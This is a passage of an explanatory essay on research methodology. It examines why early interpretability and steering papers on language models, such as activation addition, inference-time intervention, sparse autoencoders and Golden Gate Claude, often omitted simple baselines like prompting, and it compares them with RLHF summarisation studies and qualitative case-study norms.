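# Why alignment method papers initially omitted simple baselines

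## What a simple baseline is and what leaving one out means

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers look for where a language model internally represents a property, such as the truth of a statement or the harmful intent behind a request, and use that representation to detect the property or change the model's behaviour. Since about 2022 they have proposed a series of such methods, and several of the papers introducing them contain no comparison with an obvious, simpler alternative, such as asking for the behaviour in the prompt or training a small classifier on labelled examples. Later comparisons often favoured the simpler method. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that prompting steered two language models better, on average, than any method that worked on the models' internals.

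To explain why the first papers didn't compare their methods with the simple one that won, we need to define what would have counted as that comparison. Researchers use the word "baseline" so loosely that a paper can include three baselines and still omit the one that matters to someone choosing a method.

### The methods

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations. The list often has several thousand numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A "direction" is a way of moving through that space.

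A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the tool to study what the middle layers of a network contribute. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical later use, in which researchers ran true and false statements through Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open model, and recorded the activations at its twelfth layer. After some preprocessing, a linear classifier separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy on statements it had not seen.

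Difference-in-means gets a direction with no training at all. One averages the activations over examples that contain a concept, averages them over examples that don't, and subtracts:

w = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

To score how strongly the concept is present in a new activation, the researcher multiplies the activation by w, number by number, and adds up the results. The researcher can also use w to steer the model, which means altering its activations while it runs. This is done by replacing h with h + αw and choosing the strength α by trial. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the text degenerates. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025), a model pushed hard along one direction mostly repeated the word "school".

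All of this assumes that one knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without a list of concepts, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation list x as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients z. The penalty pushes most of the coefficients to zero. Each dictionary item is called a latent. After training, people or another language model name each latent by reading the texts that activate it. To steer the model, researchers increase the coefficient of the latent they have chosen. The dictionaries are big. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents for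 a single layer of a two-billion-parameter model, using 500 million tokens of text. Each took about twelve hours to train on one data-centre chip.

Prompting and fine-tuning are the established ways to change a model's behaviour, and neither requires looking at its activations. Prompting puts a written instruction before the user's request. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on examples of the wanted behaviour.

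### Five comparisons that go by one name

A simple baseline is a well-known method that needs few resources and that someone could use instead of the new method to do the same job. Being a usable alternative distinguishes it from four other comparisons that are also called "baselines".

The unmodified model shows how often the behaviour occurs without the method. A random control, such as a random direction of the same size, shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. Both are control conditions, which establish that an effect is real. A comparison with an earlier elaborate method shows progress within a family of methods. SAEs, for example, now come in several variants, most of them designed to fix a fault in a predecessor, but beating the predecessor doesn't show whether SAEs are worth using. An upper bound shows how much a new method could still improve, and usually relies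 on information that the method doesn't use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built one for a small task in which GPT-2 has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. They computed a dictionary from labels for the names and their order, and used it as the target for SAEs.

Medicine has stricter terms for these comparisons. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on trial design, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), distinguishes a no-treatment group, a placebo group and an active control, which is a group that receives a treatment already in use. These correspond roughly to the unmodified model, the random direction and the simple baseline. According to the guidance, trials with a placebo but no active control "give little useful information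 about comparative effectiveness".

Suppose a team wants a model to admit uncertainty when it lacks the facts, and measures how often the model does so. This example and its numbers are invented to illustrate the differences.

| Condition | Answers that admit uncertainty | What steering's 60% shows beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 10% | Steering changes the behaviour, by 50 points |
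| Random direction, same size | 11% | The effect depends on this particular direction |
| Earlier steering method | 45% | The new method is the better way to steer |
| One-sentence prompt | 75% | Steering is the weaker of two ways to get the behaviour |
| Fine-tuning on a large labelled set | 90% | Steering leaves 30 points unclaimed |

A paper that reported only the first three rows would contain no false statement, but its reader would still choose the wrong tool. The prompt's 75% undermines the practical claim that steering is a good way to obtain the behaviour, at least on this measure, though it remains true that the direction influences whether the model admits uncertainty. The team might reply that steering holds up better when a user argues back, or that steering and prompt together reach 85%. Either could be true, but each is a new claim that requires measuring the prompt under the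 same conditions.

Recent steering results look much like the made-up ones, with exceptions. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found prompting ahead overall, but steering could match or beat it on the most coarsely defined behaviours. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. The method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on giving models a persona.

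The random-direction control rules out less than one might think, though it looks like the most rigorous of the controls. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, call it the standard evidence that a steering effect is specific to the intended concept. They compared a vector meant to reduce sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with 320 random directions, each scaled to disturb the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. None of the random directions changed the behaviour as much. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. The cosines between the random directions and the real one had a standard deviation of 0.014, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical. The result therefore shows that a push in just any direction would not have the same effect, but it is weak evidence for anything more specific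 and no evidence about how prompting would compare.

Korznikov and colleagues, for example, use "baseline" for what the definition above would call a control condition. They froze parts of their SAEs at random values, trained the rest, and found that these versions scored nearly as well as the full ones. The partly frozen SAEs scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how interpretable the latents were, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts from a few latents. They are controls because nobody would pick a random dictionary to do a job. Nearly tying with a control is worse for a method than losing to a good prompt.

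### Three kinds of omission

The most basic omission is to include no simple baseline at all. This can be hard to notice in a paper that scores its method by an internal metric, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs activations, because a prompt doesn't reconstruct activations and so can't be scored. The omission becomes visible only when there is a downstream task, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe as a task that can be stated without reference to interpretability.

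A paper can also include a simple baseline but tune it badly. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) shows how much tuning can matter. Its method answers yes-no questions without labels by looking for a direction in a model's activations along which a statement and its negation get opposite answers. The method averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for simply asking the models. But the models leaned towards one answer regardless of the question. When the researchers shifted the threshold so that half the answers came out each way, the accuracy of asking rose to 67.2%. Without that adjustment, the paper would have reported a lead of 8.4 points instead of 4.0.

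Poor tuning can hurt the elaborate method too. Arad and colleagues argue that earlier tests chose SAE latents by the texts that activate them rather than by their effect on the output, which is what matters for steering. Discarding latents with little effect on the output raised the steering score in one setting from 0.293 to 0.546, out of a possible 2. Prompting still ranked higher, at 1.075, but the gap between SAEs and the other internal methods narrowed considerably. The drug-trial guidance likewise warns about poor dosing on either side of a comparison, since a treatment may look ineffective because the trial gave too low a dose of it.

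In the last kind of omission, a paper includes a baseline, but the comparison doesn't test the paper's claim. The guidance describes a trial that enrols patients the old drug has already failed to help. The new drug will probably win, but the result will be weak evidence about patients in general. Similarly, if a team claimed that steering resists hostile users but compared it with a prompt on friendly ones, the results table would include prompting but the claim would remain untested.

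### Hard cases

It is harder to decide what counts as a simple baseline when the simpler method uses something the new method does without. Burns and colleagues also trained an ordinary supervised probe, which reached 83.7%, more than 12 points above their method. They call the probe a ceiling because it uses labels, but it could also be considered a simple baseline.

Whether the probe counts as a simple baseline depends on what the method is for. The paper's stated aim was to find out what a model represents as true when humans can't supply correct answers. Nobody could train the probe without those answers, so for that purpose its 83.7% is an upper bound, and the simple baseline is asking the model. For someone who wants a truth classifier on topics where labels are easy to get, the probe is the right tool, and the same 83.7% is a baseline result. Because the probe's role depends on what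 the paper claims, a reader has to check whether the experiments test the claim made in the introduction.

SAEs raise the same problem, since they too learn without labels. Smith and colleagues wrote that it would be unsurprising for a supervised probe to beat an SAE on data like the probe's training data. They addressed this fairly by testing both on a task where they thought the SAE might have an advantage, detecting harmful requests disguised by tricks absent from the training set. The linear probe was nearly perfect there as well.

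Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be poor at acting on known concepts and still be especially good at discovering unknown ones. A probe for a concept chosen in advance is not a baseline for discovery. This is a reasonable objection to many of the negative results, but discovery can have a simple baseline too. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels describe using SAEs to find accidental regularities in datasets, for instance that the AI-written texts in one collection ended with a full stop more often than the human ones. They believed at first that only an SAE could do this, but then a colleague suggested checking which tokens scored highest on an ordinary probe. That worked too, though it took more effort and they doubted it would work on every dataset.

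Whether a baseline counts as "well-known" depends on the date and the field. Marks and Tegmark proposed difference-in-means probing in *The Geometry of Truth* in 2023, as an alternative to the usual way of fitting a probe. By 2025, Wu and colleagues could use it as a low-compute baseline for SAEs. With a correction for correlated activations, however, the method is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936, so a method can be standard in one field and still count as a contribution in another. It would be harsh to fault a 2022 paper for omitting difference-in-means, but much less harsh to fault it for omitting a prompting baseline.

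### What a gap can reveal about motive

Finding out why a paper left out a comparison takes evidence from outside its results table, because the omission looks the same whatever the cause. The researchers may not have thought of the comparison, or they may have run it, found that the baseline beat their method, and not reported it. The models available at the time may have followed prompts too poorly for the comparison to be interesting, or the paper may have had a different aim.

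Authors sometimes supply the missing baseline themselves. Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline, and that this was discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win". Their account shows how a team can end up with a weak baseline without intending to mislead, because it is easy to stop looking for a better one when the results look good. But since Kantamneni and Engels kept looking, their account is poor evidence about teams that stopped.

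Simple baselines can get stronger with newer models. Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja trained steering vectors for Google's Gemini 1.5 models that raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, by more than 10%. When they moved to the next version of the models, prompting had improved so much that the vectors no longer beat it, and the project ended. A prompt that beats a method in 2025 might therefore have lost to it on 2022 models, so the later result alone doesn't show that the original paper left out a baseline that would have won.

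Several of the unfavourable tests of SAEs came from people with a stake in the method. Smith and colleagues say they had put much of their energy into SAEs before running their test. Two members of that team also co-wrote *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which found no consistent gain over strong baselines. These cases count against deliberate avoidance as a general explanation for the missing baselines, though enthusiasm for the method may have delayed the tests.

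Finally, cost is a poor excuse for omitting a one-sentence prompt, which takes minutes to try, though it may explain why one was badly tuned. Cost could be a better reason for omitting a baseline that needs labelled data, depending on prices at the time of the original paper. Wu and colleagues had a language model write their training examples for under $0.00006 each, or less than a cent for the 144 examples for one concept. But they used a model released in July 2024, and a team working in 2022 would have faced different prices.

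## What the first papers compared their methods with

Nearly all the papers that introduced steering methods and sparse autoencoders in 2023 and 2024 included some comparison, usually with the unmodified model and sometimes with random directions. Only some also tested a simple baseline on the task the method was supposed to do. Two steering papers from 2023 included both prompting and fine-tuning, and in one of them a prompt beat the new method on the main measure. An explanation therefore has to account for why some papers included these comparisons while others from the same months did not.

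### Activation addition

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, proposed a steering method that needs no training and no labelled data. They ran the model on two short prompts that differ in the wanted property, such as "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted one set from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a strength c and added it to the activations while the model processed the user's text:

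h′ = h + c(h₊ − h₋)

This is difference-in-means with one example on each side. The researchers picked the layer and the strength by trying a grid of values. They mainly used GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unmodified model continued with an insult, while the model steered with the love-minus-hate vector continued with a declaration of love.

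The paper made two practical claims about its method. The first was that users could control the sentiment, topic and style of a model's output without harming its other abilities. The second was that the method takes far less computation and effort than two competitors, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's choices between outputs guide the training.

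Most of the measurements concerned a single vector, for weddings, and these tests all compared GPT-2-XL with the vector to GPT-2-XL without it. On 300,000 web documents, half of them containing wedding words, the steered model predicted the wedding-related text better, with little change on the rest. The researchers also added the vector at each of the model's 48 layers in turn, and had the model continue the sentence "I went up to my friend and said" 200 times per layer. At the best layer, more than 90% of the steered continuations contained a wedding word, against about 2% without steering. On 29,774 factual sentences with a missing word, steering made almost no difference to the answers.

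In an appendix, the researchers added random vectors as a control. A random vector scaled to the size of a weak anger vector had no visible effect on the character of the text, although random vectors shifted the model's next-word probabilities more than the anger vector did.

Another appendix comes close to a simple baseline. To test whether activation addition is just a form of prompting, the researchers put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence and measured how well the unmodified model predicted what followed. The extra word made predictions on unrelated sentences much worse, which the vector did not, and they concluded that steering works at least partly by another mechanism. That conclusion is reasonable, but the experiment does little to show which method to use. Nobody who wanted a model to talk about weddings would prompt it with one word, and they would care about the text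 it generates, not how well it predicts existing sentences. The test that counted wedding words in generated text had no prompted run. Adding one would have meant writing a sentence or two about weddings before the opening line and generating another 200 continuations.

The researchers had considered prompting, so oversight doesn't explain its omission as a baseline in this paper. They argued that a vector's strength can be adjusted gradually, while a word is either in the prompt or not, and that a vector takes up no space in the context window. They also conceded that needing to search for a prompt pair, a layer and a strength made their method less user-friendly than simple prompting. Concealment also seems an unlikely explanation, because the paper lists vectors that failed and discloses that its examples were the best of three continuations and that the researchers dropped one of twelve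 vectors because its output was unimpressive.

The work first appeared as an online post made up largely of examples, and much of the systematic measurement came afterwards. A later forum announcement, *ActAdd Steering Language Models Without Optimization*, describes the paper as a write-up of that work with "a few systematic tests" added.

### Steering papers that tested prompting

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was published two months before the activation addition paper and presented a steering method with a much fuller set of comparisons. Turner and colleagues discussed it in their paper as a similar method developed independently.

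Li and colleagues wanted LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, to give more truthful answers. Each layer of such a model contains several attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another. The researchers trained a linear probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time on answers it had not seen. They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes, 48 of them in the main setting, and shifted the activations of each while the model wrote its answer:

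h′ = h + ασθ

Here θ is the truthful direction for that head, σ is how much activations vary along it, and α is a strength that the researchers tuned.

They tested the method on TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning on true and false answers, and few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. Because prompt length is limited, all the methods learned from the same 5% of the questions, about forty. The results below are from the paper's June 2024 revision.

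| Condition (LLaMA-7B) | Truthful × informative | Truthful | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% | 24.2% |
| Few-shot prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% | 32.5% |
| Inference-time intervention | 43.5% | 49.1% | 25.9% |
| Few-shot prompt and intervention | 51.4% | 53.5% | 32.5% |

The prompt scored six points higher than the intervention on the main score, though the two nearly tied on truthfulness alone. The difference arose because the prompted model's answers were practically always informative, while the steered model's were informative only about 89% of the time, judging by the ratio of the two columns. Adding the intervention to the prompt raised the main score by another 1.9 points but did not improve multiple-choice results.

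One of the first steering papers included a reasonably strong simple baseline, a few-shot prompt, which outperformed the paper's own method on the original model. Li and colleagues did not treat this as a defeat, because they regarded prompting as something to combine with their method. This is fair, and the results for the two combined support it. But the paper's conclusion describes a significant gain over "current methods", which is true of fine-tuning but not of the few-shot prompt. The abstract leads with a different experiment, on a version of LLaMA already fine-tuned to follow instructions, where the intervention raised the main score from 32.5% to 65.1%. That experiment has no few-shot comparison, so someone who read only the abstract would not learn that a prompt had done better on the original model.

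Li and colleagues also compared four ways of choosing the direction, tuning the strength separately for each. A random direction scored 31.2%, barely above the unmodified model's 30.5%. The direction from contrast-consistent search, the label-free method of Burns and colleagues, scored 33.4%, and the probe's own weights scored 34.8%. Difference-in-means, which takes little compute, had the highest score, 42.3%, and Li and colleagues made it their default.

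Li and colleagues left out the simple baselines later in the same paper, when they tested whether the intervention would help on other questions. They applied it unchanged to three further datasets and compared it only with the unmodified model. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on a broad exam-style test. The team had run prompting and fine-tuning for its main result, so the researchers' general attitude to baselines can't be the whole explanation for the omission.

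*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* followed in December 2023. It extends activation addition by averaging over hundreds of contrasting pairs instead of relying on one, which reduces noise in the vector, and by adding the vector at every position after the user's prompt. The researchers compared the method with supervised fine-tuning and with system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. They list this comparison among the differences from earlier work, so by the end of 2023 running the simple baseline could be a selling point for a steering paper. The activation addition paper, from August, lacked the comparison. Its first author, Alex Turner, also co-wrote the December paper, which used a newer model.

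Zou, Phan and colleagues' *Representation Engineering* (2023) came between the two and is harder to classify. They were introducing a research area more than a single method, and wanted to "showcase" what it could do for honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and other problems. Their comparisons vary by application. When they read answers to standard question sets off a model's activations, they compared the results with few-shot prompting, which researchers already used for that task. When they steered a model towards honesty, they compared their variants with the unmodified model and with activation addition, but not with an instruction to be honest.

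### The first sparse autoencoders

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham et al., 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., Anthropic, 2023) argued that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into parts that people can understand. Neither paper presented SAEs as a better way to detect a known concept or control a model's behavior.

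Bricken and colleagues worked with a one-layer language model, small enough to study closely. They compared the SAE's latents with the model's own neurons, the units whose outputs make up the activations, and found the latents much easier to interpret. Inspecting neurons is a real alternative to fitting an SAE and requires no setup, so neurons are a simple baseline for finding readable parts, by the definition used for steering methods. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison on a larger model in *Scaling Monosemanticity* and explained why it matters. They wrote that if the latents only mirrored neurons, fitting an SAE would not be particularly useful, because one could find the same things by looking at the neurons.

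Cunningham and colleagues went further, comparing their latents with neurons, random directions and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), a technique more than a century old that finds the directions along which data vary most. They used an automated test in which a language model describes what activates a latent, neuron or direction, and the test then measures how well the description predicts new activations. The latents scored higher. In a second experiment, on the name-completion task that Makelov and colleagues also used, changing a small number of latents altered the output more effectively than changing the same number of PCA directions. PCA is a very suitable simple baseline for this claim because it is well known, takes little compute and needs no labels.

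Neither paper compared its method with a linear probe, the obvious baseline for detecting a known concept. It would be harsh to call this an omission in 2023, when the claim was that people could interpret the latents. The probe became the relevant comparison once researchers began to suggest that latents could be used to detect deception or dangerous knowledge in working systems.

### Golden Gate Claude

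In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested whether the technique would work at all on a large model. They trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million latents, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling to the public. They found latents for famous people, cities, errors in code, flattery and deception. Many of these latents responded to the same idea in several languages and in pictures.

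One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. To check what it did, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal value while the model answered questions. When asked about itself, Claude replied as though it were the bridge. Two days after publishing the paper, Anthropic opened a version of the steered model to the public for a day as Golden Gate Claude, which became the best-known demonstration of SAEs.

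The other steering examples also show the steered output beside the default output. When the researchers raised a latent for code errors, the model reported an error in a correct program. When they pushed the same latent far below zero, the model ignored a real bug and, with a small change to the prompt, rewrote the line without it. When they raised a latent for addition, the model gave 3 as the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. None of the examples has a third column with the output of a prompted model.

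A co-author of AxBench, the 2025 comparison in which prompting performed best, has since objected that the Golden Gate work was not compared with robust baselines such as simple prompting, or with other leading interpretability methods. The steering examples do lack a comparison with prompting. A one-line instruction to speak as the Golden Gate Bridge would probably have produced similar answers, and the examples don't show which approach gives better control or does less damage to the rest of the model's behaviour.

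The paper did include serious comparisons, so the rest of the objection is too sweeping if it means there were none. Templeton and colleagues tested their latents against neurons in several ways. For 82% of a random sample of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. In an automated interpretability test, 100 random latents did significantly better than 100 random neurons. They also discussed linear probes. *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge*, a commentary written after the release, summarises a short passage near the end of the paper that compares the method with older ones. According to that passage, an SAE has to be trained only once for each model, after which looking for another concept takes little extra work, and it can reveal things that nobody thought to look for.

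Both points are reasonable, but judging the one about labelling and compute requires figures that depend on how many concepts one wants. A probe needs new labelled examples for each concept, while a large SAE takes a lot of compute to train before it can be used to find any. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary did not activate once in a sample of ten million tokens, so a large share of that compute went to latents that did nothing.

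Whether the missing prompt baseline matters also depends on which of the paper's claims is being tested. Templeton and colleagues used steering mainly as evidence that they had interpreted the latents correctly. They had named the bridge latent from the texts that activated it, and when they raised it in unrelated conversations, the model talked about the bridge. Raising an unrelated latent by the same amount would have tested that inference better than a prompt, which has no bearing on it. But the paper also lists the use of latents to steer large models among its key results, and its introduction presents the work as an answer to the worry that SAEs might never contribute to AI safety in practice. Prompting is the relevant alternative to compare with steering when evaluating those claims.

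Outsiders could not easily run the missing comparison themselves, because Anthropic published neither the weights nor the size of Claude 3 Sonnet. Anyone could prompt the model, but only Anthropic could steer it, apart from the one-day demonstration. When Wu and colleagues ran the comparison in AxBench eight months later, they had to use different models and SAEs, so their result is evidence about the method rather than a rerun of Golden Gate Claude.

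Anthropic, the laboratory behind the best-known case of a missing baseline, published a careful comparison of SAE latents with a simple baseline later in 2024, when the task was to classify text. In a study on Transformer Circuits Thread, its interpretability team's site, researchers trained classifiers to recognise text about biological weapons. Some used SAE latents as input, and others were ordinary linear probes on the activations themselves. The latents could be competitive, and they had advantages in a few situations. But the researchers called the ordinary probe "a strong baseline" and advised that it might be the better choice where accuracy matters more than the particular benefits of latents.

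### Learning from human preferences

Such comparisons were normal in an older line of alignment research. At OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and Stiennon and colleagues, in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), trained models to write summaries that people like. In this early form of RLHF, people picked the best of four summaries in the 2019 study and the better of two in the 2020 study. The researchers trained a second model to predict these choices, then trained the first model to write summaries that the second one rated highly.

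Both teams compared the result with a suitably prompted pretrained model and with a model fine-tuned on summaries written by people. In the 2020 study, people preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a fine-tuned model ten times as large. This comparison with a simple baseline supports the claim that feedback is worth collecting.

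The 2019 study also included a trivial baseline that copied the first three sentences of the article. This baseline helped readers judge how much the training had added, because the models trained on feedback had themselves learned mostly to copy whole sentences. The researchers warned that the raters might be relying on simple rules of thumb.

Preference learning papers deserve less credit for including simple baselines than the contrast first suggests, because these baselines were already available. Fine-tuning on examples is the first stage of RLHF, so the researchers already had the fine-tuned model when they made the comparison. Copying the opening sentences was a customary baseline in news summarisation long before OpenAI worked on the task. Still, preference learning researchers also reported comparisons that did not favour their method. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic paper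 on RLHF as finding that a prompt with fifty examples did significantly better on TruthfulQA than RLHF, and they give this as their reason for treating few-shot prompting as a strong baseline. Their own comparison therefore came partly from earlier work on preference learning, along with the benchmark.

### The pattern to be explained

The table compares the papers and lists as "missing" only the comparisons relevant to the claim in the second column.

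| Paper and date | Main claim | Comparisons made | Missing simple baseline | Who supplied it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Feedback improves summaries | Prompted model, fine-tuning, human summaries | None | – |
| Li and colleagues, June 2023 | Shifting attention heads makes answers more truthful | Unmodified model, few-shot prompt, fine-tuning, random and other directions | None on the main benchmark; prompting on the three other datasets | – |
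| Turner and colleagues, August 2023 | Vectors control topic and sentiment cheaply | Unmodified model, random vectors, a one-word prompt on text prediction only | Prompting and fine-tuning on the steering task | *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, for a successor method, 4 months later |
| Cunningham and colleagues, September 2023 | SAE latents are interpretable | Neurons, PCA, random directions | None for this claim | – |
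| Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | SAE latents are interpretable | Neurons | PCA | Cunningham and colleagues, a month earlier |
| Zou and colleagues, October 2023 | Representations can be read and controlled | Few-shot prompt for reading; activation addition for steering | An instruction to be honest | Wu and colleagues, for steering in general, 15 months later |
| *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, December 2023 | Averaged vectors steer a chat model | System prompts, fine-tuning | Neither of the main ones | – |
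| Templeton and colleagues, May 2024 | SAEs work on a large model, and their latents steer it | Default output, neurons; a discussion of probes | Prompting in the steering examples | Wu and colleagues, on other models, 8 months later |

The table covers prominent papers, not a random sample, so it can't show how often papers in general omitted baselines. Nearly all the papers in the table included control conditions. Papers that made claims about what a model's activations contain, or how readable a set of directions is, usually compared their method with a simple alternative suited to the claim, such as neurons or PCA. Baselines were missing mostly when papers claimed that a method was a useful way to change what a model does, and the simplest baseline, prompting, was missing most often.

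The two steering papers that tested both prompting and fine-tuning built their vectors from sizeable sets of labelled examples, which could be reused for fine-tuning with little extra work. Turner and colleagues had only a pair of prompts, and Templeton and colleagues had only a latent, so both would have needed new data for fine-tuning. That doesn't explain why they left out prompting, which required no new data. The lack of a score can't fully explain it either, because the wedding experiment had a usable score but no prompted run.

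Some papers used simple baselines before others omitted them, so researchers did not simply start without baselines and gradually learn to use them. Preference learning papers included them by 2019. Burns and colleagues compared their method with asking the model directly in 2022, and Li and colleagues tested a strong prompt as a baseline in June 2023, before the papers that left prompting out. For steering vectors, the missing comparison came within months. SAEs took longer. They were compared with probes in late 2024 and with prompting, in a large test, in January 2025, after many researchers had already committed to the method.

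Li and colleagues included the prompt in their results table, where it had the best main score, but didn't mention it in the abstract. An explanation only of why researchers don't run a baseline would therefore not cover their paper.

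## Case studies as the standard of evidence

The first explanation for the missing baselines is that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations, often treated one sufficiently striking example as enough to establish a result. By that standard, comparing a steering vector with a prompt can seem unnecessary, because the example has already established the result.

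### Neural networks as specimens

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out this approach in *Zoom In*, while working at OpenAI. They studied an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and traced its "circuits", small groups of neurons and the weighted connections between them. They compared their work to early biology, where Robert Hooke's discovery of the cell changed science even though it was qualitative. Microscopes had languished for about fifty years, they wrote, before Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell.

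Olah and colleagues also borrowed from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who described fields that lack a shared paradigm and so can't agree on what to study or how to judge results. They thought interpretability was such a field. Some researchers wanted a benchmark for how effective interpretability methods were, and others wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues suggested studying a network as biologists study an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it and testing them. They complained that existing standards tended to measure whether a method was useful instead of whether anyone was learning something true.

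That complaint is directly relevant to baselines because prompting can serve as a baseline for a method that changes a model's behavior, but not for a claim about what a neuron detects.

The case studies in *Zoom In* involved more evidence than the term suggests. The researchers gave seven arguments that a family of neurons that seemed to detect curves really did so. They generated images that made the neurons fire, looked at the photographs that activated them most, and tested them on artificial curves. They rotated pictures until one neuron stopped firing and its neighbour started. They read a curve-detecting procedure off the incoming weights and checked that later neurons used the result to build circles and spirals. Finally, they set all the weights by hand and got a close imitation of the original neurons. All this evidence is about whether the neurons detect curves, and nobody had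 a reason to test whether they do so better than ordinary image software.

The approach drew objections within months. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that a vivid picture makes people feel they understand a network whether or not it is faithful to the network, and that people who judge pictures by eye can cherry-pick without meaning to. They cited *Zoom In* among work whose claims rested solely on visualisation or other qualitative properties, which seems unfair to a paper that rebuilt a circuit by hand. They recommended falsifiable hypotheses, more quantification and experiments with people. But like the people they criticised, they were mainly asking whether the findings were real. When they complained that studies of one family of methods lacked a "baseline", they meant a null hypothesis, a kind of control condition.

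### Olah and Jermyn's argument

Four years later, Olah and Jermyn at Anthropic gave the standard its fullest defence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They observe that young sciences are often qualitative and become quantitative as they mature. Biologists, for example, discovered cells long before anyone counted white blood cells in cancer research. Most researchers train in mature disciplines, where the standard measures are well understood, and they may bring the wrong instincts to a field that has no such measures. In interpretability, people still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of "features".

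Their next premise is that a summary number leaves out most of what it summarises. They illustrate it with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look completely different when plotted. Relying on a number is safe only when one knows what it measures. Olah and Jermyn describe researchers who define a metric, assert that it corresponds to some interesting property, and then measure it very rigorously, with error bars that don't show whether the metric tracks the property.

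Measurements are also most useful when there are few hypotheses to compare. A physicist can design one that separates general relativity from a particular rival. But a nineteenth-century physicist listing explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics, and no single measurement would have suggested it. A young field still has to find out which hypotheses to consider, and the argument goes that researchers need to look directly at rich data to do that.

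To tell a real qualitative finding from an illusion, Olah and Jermyn look for what they call the signal of structure. This is a pattern that can't have come from the measuring instrument or any other outside source, and so must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. They compare it to an informal version of statistical significance. Researchers use a significance test to check whether chance could explain the data as well as a hypothesis chosen in advance. Here, the observer notices a pattern nobody predicted that is too intricate for chance to be a credible explanation. Cells under a microscope meet this standard, and would even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull objects and left them out of his book, so cherry-picking, usually a serious fault, does no harm in such a case.

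Olah and Jermyn expect good metrics to grow out of qualitative work, but they warn that researchers can very easily fool themselves with it.

This view can lead researchers to omit baselines, because they can't compare two methods fairly if they trust no score, and they have no need to if one intricate example settles the matter. The essay appeared in March 2024, so it can't have caused the omissions of 2023. It is better evidence of an influential team's outlook, which *Zoom In* shows was already well developed in 2020.

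### The tanh penalty

Olah and Jermyn's example of misleading numbers came from their own team. The usual penalty in training an SAE keeps most coefficients at zero, but it also shrinks the ones that ought to be large. In the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and three colleagues described trying a different penalty on each coefficient z:

penalty = (A/B) tanh(Bz)

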